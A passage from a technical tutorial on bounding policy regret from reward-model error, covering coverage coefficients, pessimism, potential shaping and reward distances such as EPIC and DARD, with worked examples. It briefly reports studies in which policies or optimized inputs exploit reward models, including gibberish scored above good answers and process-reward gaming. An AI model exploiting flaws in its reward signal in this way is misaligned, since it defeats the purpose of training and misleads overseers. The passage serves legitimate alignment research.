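Jin and colleagues prove the corresponding result for values estimated from data over a fixed number of steps. With a margin of 1 at M and 0 elsewhere, the lowered proxy assigns 0 to M, and the learned policy goes left. The margin must be valid everywhere, but it only needs to be small in the states the optimal policy visits.

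### A longer route through value functions

An older argument about approximate values leads to a weaker bound from the same reward error. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, consider an agent whose estimate V̂ of the optimal value function is off by at most κ in every state. The agent acts greedily, so in each state it takes the action that maximizes immediate reward plus the discounted estimated value of the next state. They show that the value of this greedy policy in any state is at most 2γκ/(1−γ) below the optimal value.

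The proof considers the state where the agent's loss, L, is largest. The greedy action appears at least as good as the optimal one, and the estimated discounted future value of each action is off by at most γκ. If the agent behaved optimally after taking the greedy action, it would therefore lose at most 2γκ. But it continues greedily and can lose up to L from the next state, which adds at most γL after discounting. So L ≤ 2γκ + γL, which gives L ≤ 2γκ/(1−γ). If the immediate rewards are also wrong by up to ε, the bound becomes (2γκ + 2ε)/(1−γ).

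To apply this to a proxy reward, let V̂ be the optimal value function under r̂. Changing every reward by at most ε changes the value of every policy by at most ε/(1−γ), so the optimal value changes by no more than that either. Substituting κ = ε/(1−γ) gives

2γε/(1−γ)² + 2ε/(1−γ) = 2ε/(1−γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this is 20,000, a hundred times the uniform bound.

The extra factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from summing the same reward error over time twice. The value error of ε/(1−γ) already includes the reward error of all future steps, and the recursion for L then allows the agent to lose up to twice that value error at each step.

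The process with two actions that lead back to the same state shows why the agent cannot lose that much. Under the proxy, which assigns 0.5 to both actions, each has a Q-value of 50. The true optimal Q-values are 60 for a and 0.4 + 0.99 × 60 = 59.8 for b, so the proxy's Q-values are too low by 10 and 9.8. These errors almost cancel when the agent compares the two actions. Choosing b loses 0.2 per step, or 20 in total. If we knew only that no Q-value is off by more than 10, one estimate could be 10 too high and the other 10 too low, and a mistake could lose 20 per step, or 2,000 in total.

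The lecture notes *Model approximation* (2024) derive both bounds together, for costs instead of rewards. The smaller bound depends on how much the true and approximate models differ when both use the approximate model's optimal values, and the larger on how much they differ when both use the true optimal values. If only the reward is wrong, this difference is at most ε either way, so the larger bound adds nothing. The notes also bound the regret of an agent that acts greedily on the approximate values but uses the true model to look one step ahead. This agent should in principle do better than π̂, yet its bound is larger by a factor of 1/(1−γ). According to the notes, this hints that the value-function bound could be tighter.

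The value-function approach remains useful when the estimates do not come from a proxy reward, for instance when a neural network predicts returns directly. Singh and Yee point out that κ can't be computed in practice, because that requires the optimal values. But one can compute how far V̂ is from satisfying its one-step equation. If the largest discrepancy is δ, then κ is at most δ/(1−γ), and the notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* give the resulting bound of 2γδ/(1−γ)². A proxy reward can't be checked for internal consistency in this way. Every function of states and actions is a consistent reward, so finding an error requires comparing the proxy with the true reward.

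### Can one know that the error is small everywhere?

In a small process, designers can check every state-action pair. Suppose they collect n noisy labels for each of N pairs, where the labels lie between 0 and 1 and average out to the true reward. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the mean of the labels for one pair is likely to stray from the truth. Dividing the permitted probability of failure δ among the pairs extends the guarantee to all of them, which Buckman and colleagues do for one-step value estimates. For rewards alone, the result is that with probability at least 1 − δ, every pair has an error of at most

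√( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) )

With 1,000 pairs and δ = 0.05, reaching ε = 0.1 takes 530 labels per pair. At γ = 0.99, this guarantees a regret of at most 20, out of a possible 100. Lowering ε to 0.01, which lowers the regret bound to 2, takes about 53,000 labels per pair, or 53 million altogether. The number of labels per pair grows only with the logarithm of N, but every pair needs its own labels.

If there are too many pairs to label, the designers have to extrapolate, and the guarantee depends on what they know about the true reward. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, mention some favourable cases. For example, m exact samples of a one-variable polynomial of degree less than m determine its value everywhere. Similarly, if the true reward is a weighted sum of a few known, bounded features, a small error in the weights means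 a small error at every input. The guarantee no longer holds if the designers are wrong about the form of the reward.

Learned rewards are usually neural networks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the common design for language models, which replaces the last layer of a pretrained model with one that outputs a single score. Berner and colleagues study functions that networks with the common ReLU activation function can represent. They show that, in the worst case, the number of samples any algorithm needs to learn such a function to a given uniform accuracy grows exponentially with the number of inputs and the depth of the network, even if the algorithm chooses each sample based on the previous ones. For 15 inputs, 7 layers, weights of at most 2 and an error of at most 1/1024, this number exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe.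 A small mean squared error requires far fewer samples, and their number grows only polynomially with the number of inputs.

A small network can represent a narrow spike that lies entirely between the sample points, so the samples miss it. Berner and colleagues also give the example of a network trained on 1,000 samples of a function of one variable. Its average error is 0.0028 and its largest is 0.19, about 68 times as much. If these were reward errors, the uniform bound at γ = 0.99 would be 38, whereas an error of 0.0028 everywhere would give 0.56.

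The theorem covers the worst function in a large class, so it does not show that every reward is this hard to learn. Berner and colleagues note that an algorithm with more knowledge of the function may succeed, but designers would need to confirm that they are in such a favourable case. Buckman and colleagues reported in 2020 that nobody knew how to compute a valid error margin for values represented by a neural network, because each update also changes the estimates at other states. Liu and colleagues explain that, under the standard model of preferences, human comparisons determine only differences between rewards, so the error of an individual reward is undefined until the designers fix a reference point.

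Tests of reward models have found large errors that ordinary evaluation did not detect. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that the top reward model on the RewardBench 2 benchmark scored optimized gibberish above reference answers from GPT-5. The same model gave random text low scores, so random sampling would have been a poor way to find these errors. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes a similar failure in process reward models, which score the steps in a chain of reasoning. Policies trained on these scores reached near-perfect proxy rewards while the accuracy of their answers stagnated.

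## Average reward error and the coverage of training data

Training reduces a learned reward's average error under the training distribution ν, where ν(s,a) is the probability that a label concerns the pair (s,a). Let e = r̂ − r be the proxy's error. Designers can estimate the average of |e| or e² under ν by comparing the proxy with fresh labels drawn in the same way as the training data. But policy regret depends on the average of e under two other distributions, the occupancy measures of π* and π̂.

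### From the training distribution to a policy's occupancy

The density ratio of a policy π is the number of times more often π visits a pair than the training distribution does:

w^π(s,a) = d^π(s,a) / ν(s,a)

Multiplying and dividing by ν(s,a) turns an average under d^π into a weighted average under ν:

E_{d^π}[ |e| ] = Σ_{s,a} ν(s,a) w^π(s,a) |e(s,a)| = E_ν[ w^π |e| ]

This step, a change of measure, is exact if ν gives some probability to every pair that π visits. But using it directly requires knowing the error at each pair, which the designers don't, so they need a bound that separates the ratio from the error.

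One way is to replace the ratio by its largest value, C_∞(π):

E_{d^π}[ |e| ] ≤ C_∞(π) × E_ν[ |e| ]

Another is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the mean of a product is at most the product of the root mean squares. With C_2(π) for the root mean square of w^π under ν,

E_{d^π}[ |e| ] ≤ C_2(π) × √( E_ν[ e² ] )

The coverage coefficients C_∞ and C_2 both equal 1 if the policy visits each pair with exactly its probability under the training distribution, and are larger otherwise. C_2² − 1 is the chi-squared divergence of the policy's visitation distribution from the training distribution.

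As in the uniform case, regret is at most the proxy's underestimate of π*'s return plus its overestimate of π̂'s return. Bounding each with a coverage coefficient gives

J_r(π*) − J_r(π̂) ≤ (1/(1−γ)) × [ C_∞(π*) + C_∞(π̂) ] × E_ν[ |e| ]

J_r(π*) − J_r(π̂) ≤ (1/(1−γ)) × [ C_2(π*) + C_2(π̂) ] × √( E_ν[ e² ] )

In the three-state process, ν is the training policy's occupancy. The rewards depend only on the state, so ratios of state occupancies are enough.

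| Policy | Ratio at S | Ratio at G | Ratio at M | Largest ratio | Root mean square ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left (π*) | 1 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.01 | 1.005 |
| Always right (π̂) | 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 9.95 |

The proxy that assigns 1 to M has a mean absolute error of 0.0099 and a root mean square error of 0.0995 under ν. For π̂, the bound that uses the largest ratio is 100 × 100 × 0.0099 = 99, and the bound that uses the root mean square is 100 × 9.95 × 0.0995, also about 99. The actual overestimate is 99 too, because all the error is at the state with the largest ratio. The regret is 79.2, because it includes the proxy-return gap of −19.8, which these bounds also leave out.

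The optimal policy visits no state where the proxy is wrong, but average error doesn't show where the errors are. The policy therefore still adds 1 to the bound based on mean absolute error and 10 to the one based on root mean square error, for totals of 100 and 109. Squaring gives more weight to rare, large errors, so the root mean square bound is looser for a policy that closely follows the data. It is tighter when the error is spread out and the policy is concentrated on a few states. If the proxy were wrong by 0.01 in every state, the mean absolute bound for the always-right policy would be 100 and the root mean square bound would be 9.95, compared with an actual error of 1.

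The root mean square bound can be improved slightly. Adding a constant to the proxy changes all returns equally, so we can subtract the mean training error from e. The remaining error has mean zero under ν, so w^π − 1 can replace w^π in the Cauchy–Schwarz step. The coefficient then becomes the square root of the chi-squared divergence, and the standard deviation of e under ν replaces its root mean square. In the example, the two coefficients are 0.1 and 9.9 and the standard deviation is 0.099, so the bound for both policies together falls from 109 to 99.

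Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári, in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, replaced the largest ratio with the root mean square ratio in bounds for approximate value functions. In their example, the training data is uniform over a chain of N states, and the policy drifts towards one end. As the policy concentrates on the last state, the largest ratio approaches N, while the root mean square ratio approaches only √N.

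This comparison overstates the gain for reward errors, because C_∞ and C_2 multiply different averages of the error. The mean of |e| under d^π is also at most √C_∞(π) times the root mean square training error, and in the chain √C_∞ is √N as well. C_2² is the mean squared ratio under ν, which equals the mean ratio under d^π, so C_2 is much smaller than √C_∞ only if the policy rarely visits the pairs with the largest ratios. For example, if a policy spends 1% of its time at a state with ratio 10,000 and the rest where the ratio is about 1, then √C_∞ is 100 and C_2 is about 10.

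### Covering every policy

Nobody knows before training which states π̂ will visit, so a guarantee given in advance must use the largest coefficient among all policies that optimization might return. In the three-state process, the ratio of 100 matters only because the error at M makes going right look best.

Good coverage of π* alone is not enough for plain optimization, because it tends to select overestimated actions. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, prove this for a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which the agent chooses once between several actions, or arms. In one of their examples, the best arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and each of the others gives 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0. Suppose 91% of 500 samples come from the best arm and the rest are spread over 45 other arms, about one sample each.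 In more than 99% of such datasets, at least one of the other arms has an average reward above 0.5, so an agent that picks the arm with the highest average gets an expected reward 0.25 lower than the best arm's.

Researchers on approximate value functions studied the same problem under the name "concentrability". Earlier bounds, such as Singh and Yee's, used the largest value error in any state. Munos (2003), in *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration*, pointed out that most regression methods instead minimize a weighted squared error, and proved bounds that use this error. Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, analysed an algorithm that repeatedly fits a value function to sampled rewards plus discounted next-state values. Their bounds depend on how much more likely a state can be at future steps than under the sampling distribution, averaged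 over those steps with discounting.

Farahmand and colleagues quote a formula of this type. For each number of steps m, it takes the largest density ratio that any sequence of m policies can produce after m steps. It then averages these ratios over m with weights (1−γ)² m γ^{m−1}, which sum to 1. The policies may differ from step to step because the algorithm changes its policy between rounds, and each round can carry forward errors from earlier ones.

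Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler condition. The probability of each state-action pair, at every step and under every policy, must be at most C times its probability in the data. The number of samples their guarantee requires is proportional to C. Rashidinejad and colleagues instead define a coefficient for a single policy, the largest ratio of its occupancy to the data distribution. These definitions, computed over state-action pairs, give very different values in the three-state process.

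| Coverage condition | Value |
|---|---|
| Any policy at any single step (Chen and Jiang) | 10,000 |
| Occupancy of any policy | 100 |
| Occupancy of the optimal policy only | 1.01 |

The value of 10,000 comes from the first step, where a policy that goes right takes that action at S with probability 1, but that state-action pair makes up only 0.0001 of the data. An occupancy measure gives the first step a weight of 1−γ, which reduces the ratio to 100. If only the reward is uncertain, the occupancy version is enough, because the regret bound involves no other distribution.

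Even so, requiring the data to cover all policies can be stricter than necessary. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) gives the example of a two-armed bandit whose data come mostly from the good arm. A good policy should be easy to find, yet the coefficient is large because some policy chooses the bad arm. In longer problems, the worst policy's coefficient can grow exponentially with the effective horizon even if good policies have small coefficients.

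### Pessimism and single-policy coverage

Lowering the proxy by a known error margin, as described for uniform errors, removes the need to cover π̂. The same idea works when the designers know only an average error, provided they can compute the coverage of each policy. Let ε_2 be the root mean square training error, or an upper bound on it. The proxy return of any policy π is then within

B(π) = C_2(π) ε_2 / (1−γ)

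of its true return, so J_r̂(π) − B(π) is a lower bound on the true return. A pessimistic method chooses the policy π̃ that maximizes this lower bound. For any comparison policy π,

J_r(π̃) ≥ J_r̂(π̃) − B(π̃) ≥ J_r̂(π) − B(π) ≥ J_r(π) − 2B(π)

The outer inequalities apply the error bound to π̃ and to π, and the middle one holds because π̃ maximizes the lower bound. So the true return of π̃ is at most 2B(π) below that of π. This gap doesn't depend on the coverage of π̃, because the objective already penalizes policies with poor coverage.

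In the three-state process, the lower bound is 79.2 − 10 = 69.2 for always going left and 99 − 99 = 0 for always going right. The policy with the highest lower bound goes right about 3% of the time. Its regret is 2.4, within the guarantee of 2B(π*) = 20. However, if the designers believed that ε_2 was a fifth of its actual size, the same method would choose always going right.

For a bandit, Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse a method that needs no separate estimate of the error. It scores each arm by its average reward minus a penalty based on Hoeffding's inequality:

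√( ln(2K/δ) / (2N(a)) )

Here K is the number of arms, N(a) is the number of samples of arm a, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. In the example with 46 arms and 500 samples, at δ = 0.05, the best arm has about 455 samples and a score of 0.5 − 0.09 = 0.41. Another arm would need at least 11 samples, all with reward 1, to score higher.

If the best arm supplies a fraction 1/C* of the N samples, it has about N/C* of them, which determines the size of its penalty. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that, once N is large enough, the method's loss is at most

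2 √( C* ln(2K/δ) / N )

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The coverage of the other arms does not appear. The same argument works with any well-covered arm in place of the best one, so the method does nearly as well as every arm that the data cover well. (Pessimism is not always the best choice, though. If the best arm supplies more than half of the data, simply picking the most frequent arm has an expected loss that shrinks exponentially with N.)

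*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares rewards fitted to individual scores with rewards fitted to differences between scores, and its regret guarantees apply to both. In its one-step setting, the policy gives one response a to a prompt x, and the response receives a reward. There are no later steps, so the factor 1/(1−γ) is 1. The training responses come from a reference policy π_ref.

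Lee and colleagues measure the error after subtracting, for each prompt, its mean over the reference policy's responses. This leaves all comparisons between responses to the same prompt unchanged. Let ε_c be the root mean square of what remains. For a policy that always gives the response π(x), the density ratio is 1/π_ref(π(x) | x) at that response and 0 at all others. The mean squared ratio is therefore

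C(π) = E_x[ 1/π_ref(π(x) | x) ]

A greedy policy, which picks the response with the highest learned reward, has regret of at most

2 √(C_all − 1) × ε_c

For C_all, one takes the response with the lowest reference probability at each prompt, among those that some reward function in the model class would rank highest, and averages the inverse of that probability over prompts. The pessimistic policy maximizes the average learned reward minus ε_c √(C(π) − 1), and its regret is at most

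2 √(C(π*) − 1) × ε_c

The proofs use the centred version of the Cauchy–Schwarz step, which is why 1 is subtracted from each coefficient.

Suppose the reference policy gives the best response to each prompt with probability 1/5, but some reward function in the class scores highest a response that the policy gives with probability 1/10,001. If ε_c is 0.01, the pessimistic bound is 2 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.04 and the greedy bound is 2 × 100 × 0.01 = 2. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the greedy bound is useless because regret can't exceed 1.

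Lee and colleagues point out that the pessimistic policy is harder to implement because it requires the reference policy's probabilities and a value for ε_c. If rewards are fitted to individual scores and no function in the model class matches the true reward, ε_c must include the resulting error, so the designers need an upper bound on that error in advance.

The coverage of a single policy can also be poor. If each token of a 100-token response has probability 1/2 under the reference policy, given the tokens before it, the whole response has probability 2^−100. A policy that always gives this response therefore has a very large coverage coefficient. Pessimism guarantees little relative to that policy, but it still guarantees a small loss relative to policies that, like the reference policy, spread their probability over many responses.

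### Why no method can do without coverage

Neither pessimism nor any other method can remove the need for the data to cover the comparison policy. Suppose the training policy in the three-state process never goes right, so the data contain no labels for M. The true reward at M could be 0 or 1, with the rewards at S and G as before. Both possibilities produce the same data, so any method must choose the same probability p of going right in both cases.

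If M is worth 0, the regret is 79.2p. If M is worth 1, going right is optimal and the regret is 19.8 × (1−p). The worst-case regret is lowest at p = 0.2, where both equal 15.84. No method can guarantee less, however many labels it has for S and G. A pessimistic method would go left. If M is worth 1, its regret would be 19.8 relative to the optimal policy, but it would have no regret relative to the covered policy of always going left.

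With limited data, the same problem arises even if ν gives M some probability. The original training policy spends 0.99% of its time at M, so 37% of datasets with 100 independently drawn labels contain none for M, and the two possibilities look the same in those datasets. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a general limit for bandits in which the best arm makes up at least a fraction 1/C* of the data. For C* ≥ 2, every method has a worst-case expected loss of at least the order of min(1, √(C*/N)). The pessimistic method matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor. More data can therefore make up for low coverage, as long as coverage is not zero.

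Chen and Jiang call missing data a trivial failure, since one could blame it on a bad choice of training distribution. They show that even the best choice may not help. In their example, an agent moves through a tree, choosing among K actions at each of H steps, where H is the effective horizon rounded down. Every leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except one, where the probability is 1/2 + ε. The people choosing the training distribution know all this except which leaf is better.

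With two actions and γ = 0.9, the tree has 2^10 = 1,024 leaves. Whatever the training distribution, some leaf receives at most 1/1,024 of the data, and that leaf may be the good one. Finding it takes on the order of K^H/ε² samples, even if the learner can choose each sample after seeing the previous ones. Coverage therefore depends on the environment as well as the dataset, because in some environments policies can reach too many states for any dataset to cover them all.

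### Structured rewards

In the tree, knowing the rewards of the other leaves barely helps predict the reward of a given leaf. Real rewards are often more regular, so labels in one region can help predict rewards in another. Density ratios don't account for this, so they may be too pessimistic.

To account for it, suppose that the true reward and the proxy are both weighted sums of the same d features φ(s,a). The error is then θ·φ(s,a) for some unknown weights θ. Let φ̄ be the mean feature vector under d^π, and let Σ be the matrix of mean products of features under ν. The policy's mean error is θ·φ̄ and the mean squared training error is θᵀΣθ. If Σ is invertible, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

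|θ·φ̄| ≤ √( φ̄ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ̄ ) × √( θᵀ Σ θ )

The first factor on the right is a coverage coefficient for features. It is never larger than C_2(π), because φ̄ is the mean of w^π φ under ν and so depends only on the part of the density ratio that is a weighted sum of the features. If every pair has its own feature, the two coefficients are equal.

Suppose the reward error in the three-state process must be proportional to a single feature with value 0 at S, 1 at G and 2 at M. Any error at M then means an error half as large at G, where the training policy spends 98% of its time. The always-right policy has a feature coefficient of 1.96, compared with a root mean square density ratio of 9.95. For a root mean square error of 0.0995, the bound on the policy's overestimate falls from 99 to 19.5. Even if the data contained no visits to M, the coefficient would be only 1.99.

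The proxy that assigns 1 to M and is right at G violates this assumption, though. Its actual overestimate is 99, so a designer who relied on the smaller bound would underestimate it by a factor of five.

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) uses a similar coefficient that does not require linear rewards. It is the largest ratio, over all reward functions in a given class, of the mean squared error under the target policy to the mean squared error under the data. This ratio can be finite even if the largest density ratio is infinite, as long as no function in the class can be accurate on the data but inaccurate under the target policy.

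With d features, some training distribution keeps every policy's feature coefficient at or below √d, regardless of the number of states. This follows from the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem on experimental design, which Lee and colleagues cite for a closely related condition. Chen and Jiang describe another case, in which an agent sees high-dimensional images that depend on a few hidden states, such as positions in a grid. Some training distribution then has a coefficient no larger than the number of hidden states times the number of actions, even if there are unlimited possible images.

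Training data can also leave some feature directions uncovered without much harm, because weights in a direction that no response uses don't affect the policy. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studies language models trained on n prompts for which the true, linear reward is available. If the features vary in every direction, enough prompts determine the true weights exactly. If they don't, the weights can't be identified, but the loss can still shrink in proportion to 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, provided the part of any feature vector outside the directions covered by the training prompts shrinks as prompts are added.

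The benefit depends on which quantity has the simple structure. In the feature bound above, only the reward is uncertain, and the mean features of each policy follow from known transition probabilities. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) shows that when the action values are linear in known features, finding a near-optimal policy from a fixed dataset can still require exponentially many samples. This holds even if the learner observes exact rewards and transitions and has the best data distribution one could choose in advance.

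For reward models, the objection is therefore correct in principle, but designers can rely on it only if they know that the error has the assumed structure. Lee and colleagues fit linear rewards to fixed 3,072-dimensional representations from a language model, so √d is about 55, far below the inverse probability of a long response. However, this smaller coefficient is valid only if the true reward is also linear in those dimensions. Zhang and colleagues found gibberish that scored above good answers, which is evidence that the errors of real reward models can concentrate on unusual text, where labels for ordinary responses would not reveal them.

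## Which reward differences matter

All the bounds so far measure the proxy's error by the raw difference r̂ − r, which includes differences that don't affect the choice of policy. In the three-state process, the proxy 2r differs from the true reward by 0.8 at G, so the uniform bound on regret is 160. But 2r doubles every policy's return, so it ranks all policies as r does and its regret is zero.

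Two rewards can also disagree completely even when their raw difference is small. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a tiny reward and its negative. If the true reward is 0.001r and the proxy is −0.001r, they differ by at most 0.0016, and the uniform bound is 0.32. The actual regret is only 0.0792, but the best possible return under the true reward is also 0.0792, so π̂ loses everything there was to gain. Regret is therefore informative only relative to the range between the worst and best policies' returns.

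### Potential shaping

Multiplying by a positive number is one way to change a reward without changing the ranking of policies. Potential shaping is another. Here rewards may also depend on the next state, so they have the form r(s,a,s′). Choose any bounded function Φ of the state and let

r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

By the telescoping identity, the discounted sum of the added terms is −Φ(s_0) on every path. Taking expectations,

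J_{r′}(π) = J_r(π) − E_{s_0∼μ}[ Φ(s_0) ]

The policy has no influence on the first state, so the returns of all policies shift by the same constant.

Let Φ be 100 at M and 0 elsewhere. Shaping then adds 99 to the step from S to M, and 0.99 × 100 − 100 = −1 to every later step in M. A policy that always goes right gains 99 on the first step and loses a discounted total of 99 over the later steps, so its total shaping reward is 0. Individual steps around a loop may carry positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its discounted total by looping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this result is often misstated as saying that a loop generates no shaping reward.

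Shaping also makes it ambiguous where a proxy is wrong. If the same Φ is applied to the proxy that assigns 1 to M, the −1 per step cancels the error at M, leaving the true reward plus a single bonus of 99 for going right at S. Every policy has the same value under both proxies, but the original is wrong only at M and the shaped one only at S. Shaping leaves the mean absolute error in the training data at 0.0099 but raises the root mean square error from 0.0995 to 0.99. The corresponding coverage bound on π̂'s overestimate grows about tenfold, although the overestimate itself is unchanged.

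Shaping terms must use the same discount factor as training. Suppose the designers add the shaping terms above to the true reward, but training uses γ = 0.98. Going right still earns 99 immediately, but the later penalties now add up to only 49, for a net gain of 50. Going left earns 0.8 × 49 = 39.2, so the agent goes right and gets none of the true reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that any added term that is not potential shaping changes the optimal policies for some reward and some transition probabilities (cited in Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020, *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*). If the transition probabilities are known, designers can also make two other changes without affecting the optimal policies. They can move reward between the possible next states of an action, as long as the action's expected reward stays the same, and they can assign any reward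 to impossible transitions. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution. In a given environment, two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling.

### Comparing rewards with EPIC

A useful distance between rewards should ignore such changes. Gleave and colleagues proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which removes shaping and scale in two steps and needs no trained policy.

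The first step, canonicalization, replaces each reward R by

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[ γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′) ]

where the states S and S′ and the action A are independent random draws from fixed distributions. Shaping cancels term by term. Raising Φ(s) lowers R(s,a,s′) and raises −R(s,A,S′) by the same amount. Raising Φ(s′) by one unit raises R(s,a,s′) by γ and lowers γR(s′,A,S′) by γ. The last term removes any constant.

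The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, the coverage distribution, and converts it to the Pearson distance:

D_EPIC = √( (1 − ρ)/2 )

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for perfectly opposed ones. Correlation does not depend on scale, so a reward and its double have distance 0, and a reward and its negative have distance 1 even when both are tiny.

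If a reward depends only on the current state, the formula for C simplifies to γ times the difference between the next state's reward and the mean reward. In the three-state process, the next state in the training data is always G or M. The true reward is higher at G and the proxy is higher at M, so the correlation is −1 and the EPIC distance is 1. The distance is still 1 if the proxy assigns 0.81 to M, but it drops to 0 at 0.79. Regret jumps from 0 to 79.2 at the same point. The raw correlation between the two rewards in the same data was about 0.51, and it was positive only because both rewards assign 0 to S, which every policy visits equally. Canonicalization removes the contribution from S.

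With more than two destinations, the EPIC distance depends on how often each one appears in the data. Suppose the agent in S can also go to a state Z, which is worth 0 under both rewards. If the transitions are split equally among G, Z and M, the distance is 0.58. If half lead to G, 1% to M and the rest to Z, it is 0.12. If only 0.01% lead to M, it is 0.0125. The regret is 79.2 in all three cases.

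### The EPIC regret bound

Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of π̂ is at most

16 K ‖r‖₂ D_EPIC / (1−γ)

Here ‖r‖₂ is the L2 norm of the true reward, a measure of its overall size. The constant K is a coverage coefficient. At every time step, the probability of each transition under both π* and π̂ must be at most K times its probability under the coverage distribution.

The constant 16 is 2 × 2 × 4. The first 2 comes from the L2 distance between the canonical rewards, which is 2 D_EPIC after each is divided by its norm. The second 2 comes from adding the proxy's underestimate of π* to its overestimate of π̂, as in the uniform bound. The 4 comes from converting back to the original units, which multiplies by the norm of C(r). This norm can be up to 4‖r‖₂ because C(r) has four terms.

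The bound is loose in practice. Under a uniform coverage distribution, K is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 18 for the three-state process with two actions. The EPIC distance under that distribution is 0.58 and ‖r‖₂ is about 0.46, so the bound is about 7,700, while the largest possible regret is 79.2. The bound is useful because it shows that regret goes to zero as the distance does when coverage is fixed. In the example with Z, the distance fell because coverage of M fell, but K grew much faster than the distance fell. When 0.01% of transitions lead to M, K is at least 10,000 and the bound exceeds 100,000.

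### The PointMaze experiment

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in PointMaze, a simulated task in which the agent must move around a wall to reach a goal. They compared the true reward with four learned ones. One came from direct labels, one from preferences between trajectories, and two from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from demonstrations. They also built a reward by hand, called "Mirage", which equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal.

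The table gives each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, multiplied by 1,000, for three sources of transitions. The last column is the average true return of policies trained on that reward.

| Reward | Random policy | Expert policy | Mixture | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 |
| Learned from labels | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 |
| Learned from preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 |
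| AIRL, states only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 |

For the four learned rewards, a smaller distance from the true reward went with a higher return, and the ranking was the same for all three data sources. Mirage was an exception because policies trained on it did about as badly as the worst in the table, even though it was closer to the true reward than any learned reward on random-policy data and indistinguishable from the true reward on expert data. Both distances were small because the random policy rarely reaches the mirage and the expert has no reason to go there.

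The mixture exposed the flaw because the expert's actions took the agent around the wall and the random actions then took it off course. Gleave and colleagues note that any black-box test of a reward, including training a policy on it, is informative only about transitions that occur during the test. They recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions. However, they had introduced the flaw themselves and knew where it was. Designers who don't know where a flaw is can't tell from a small distance whether their data resemble the mixture or the expert's demonstrations.

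### Impossible transitions

Canonicalization draws S and S′ independently, so EPIC evaluates rewards on transitions that may never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a transition in which a home robot teleports across a room. The training data contains nothing similar, so a learned reward's value for that transition is likely to be arbitrary.

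Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), draws next states from a model of the environment:

C_DARD(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[ γR(s′,A,S″) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S′,A,S″) ]

Now S′ is a possible successor of s, and S″ a possible successor of s′. The last term still pairs states that may not follow each other, though they are usually close together. The second step computes the Pearson distance, as in EPIC.

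Wulfe and colleagues built a reward that was correct up to shaping on feasible transitions and random on all others. In a task with bouncing obstacles, policies trained on it did at least as well as policies trained on the true reward. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.64 on random-policy data, and its DARD distance was 0. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm task, a reward learned from labels led to a return of 82.3, and a reward learned from preferences led to 32.8. On random-policy data, EPIC placed the preference-based reward slightly closer to the true reward (0.165, against 0.182 for the label-based reward). DARD ranked the two correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the preference-based reward and 0.050 for the label-based one.

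DARD requires a transition model that remains valid at deployment. It also works poorly when neighbouring transitions have nearly equal rewards, because noise in the reward model then dominates the comparison. This happens, for example, with a robot that has short time steps and a smooth reward. Wulfe and colleagues prove no regret bound for DARD.

### STARC and bounds in both directions

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances between reward functions that Skalse and colleagues designed for a known environment. Each distance combines a canonicalization that removes potential shaping and S′-redistribution, a normalization that divides the result by its norm, and a metric that measures how far apart the two normalized rewards are.

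One canonicalization uses the value function of any fixed policy π under the reward in question:

c(R)(s,a,s′) = E_{S′∼P(·|s,a)}[ R(s,a,S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′) ]

Skalse and colleagues' Value-Adjusted Levelling compares rewards by their advantages A^π(s,a) for a common policy π. *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also shows that shaping a reward with a policy's value function turns it into that policy's advantage function.

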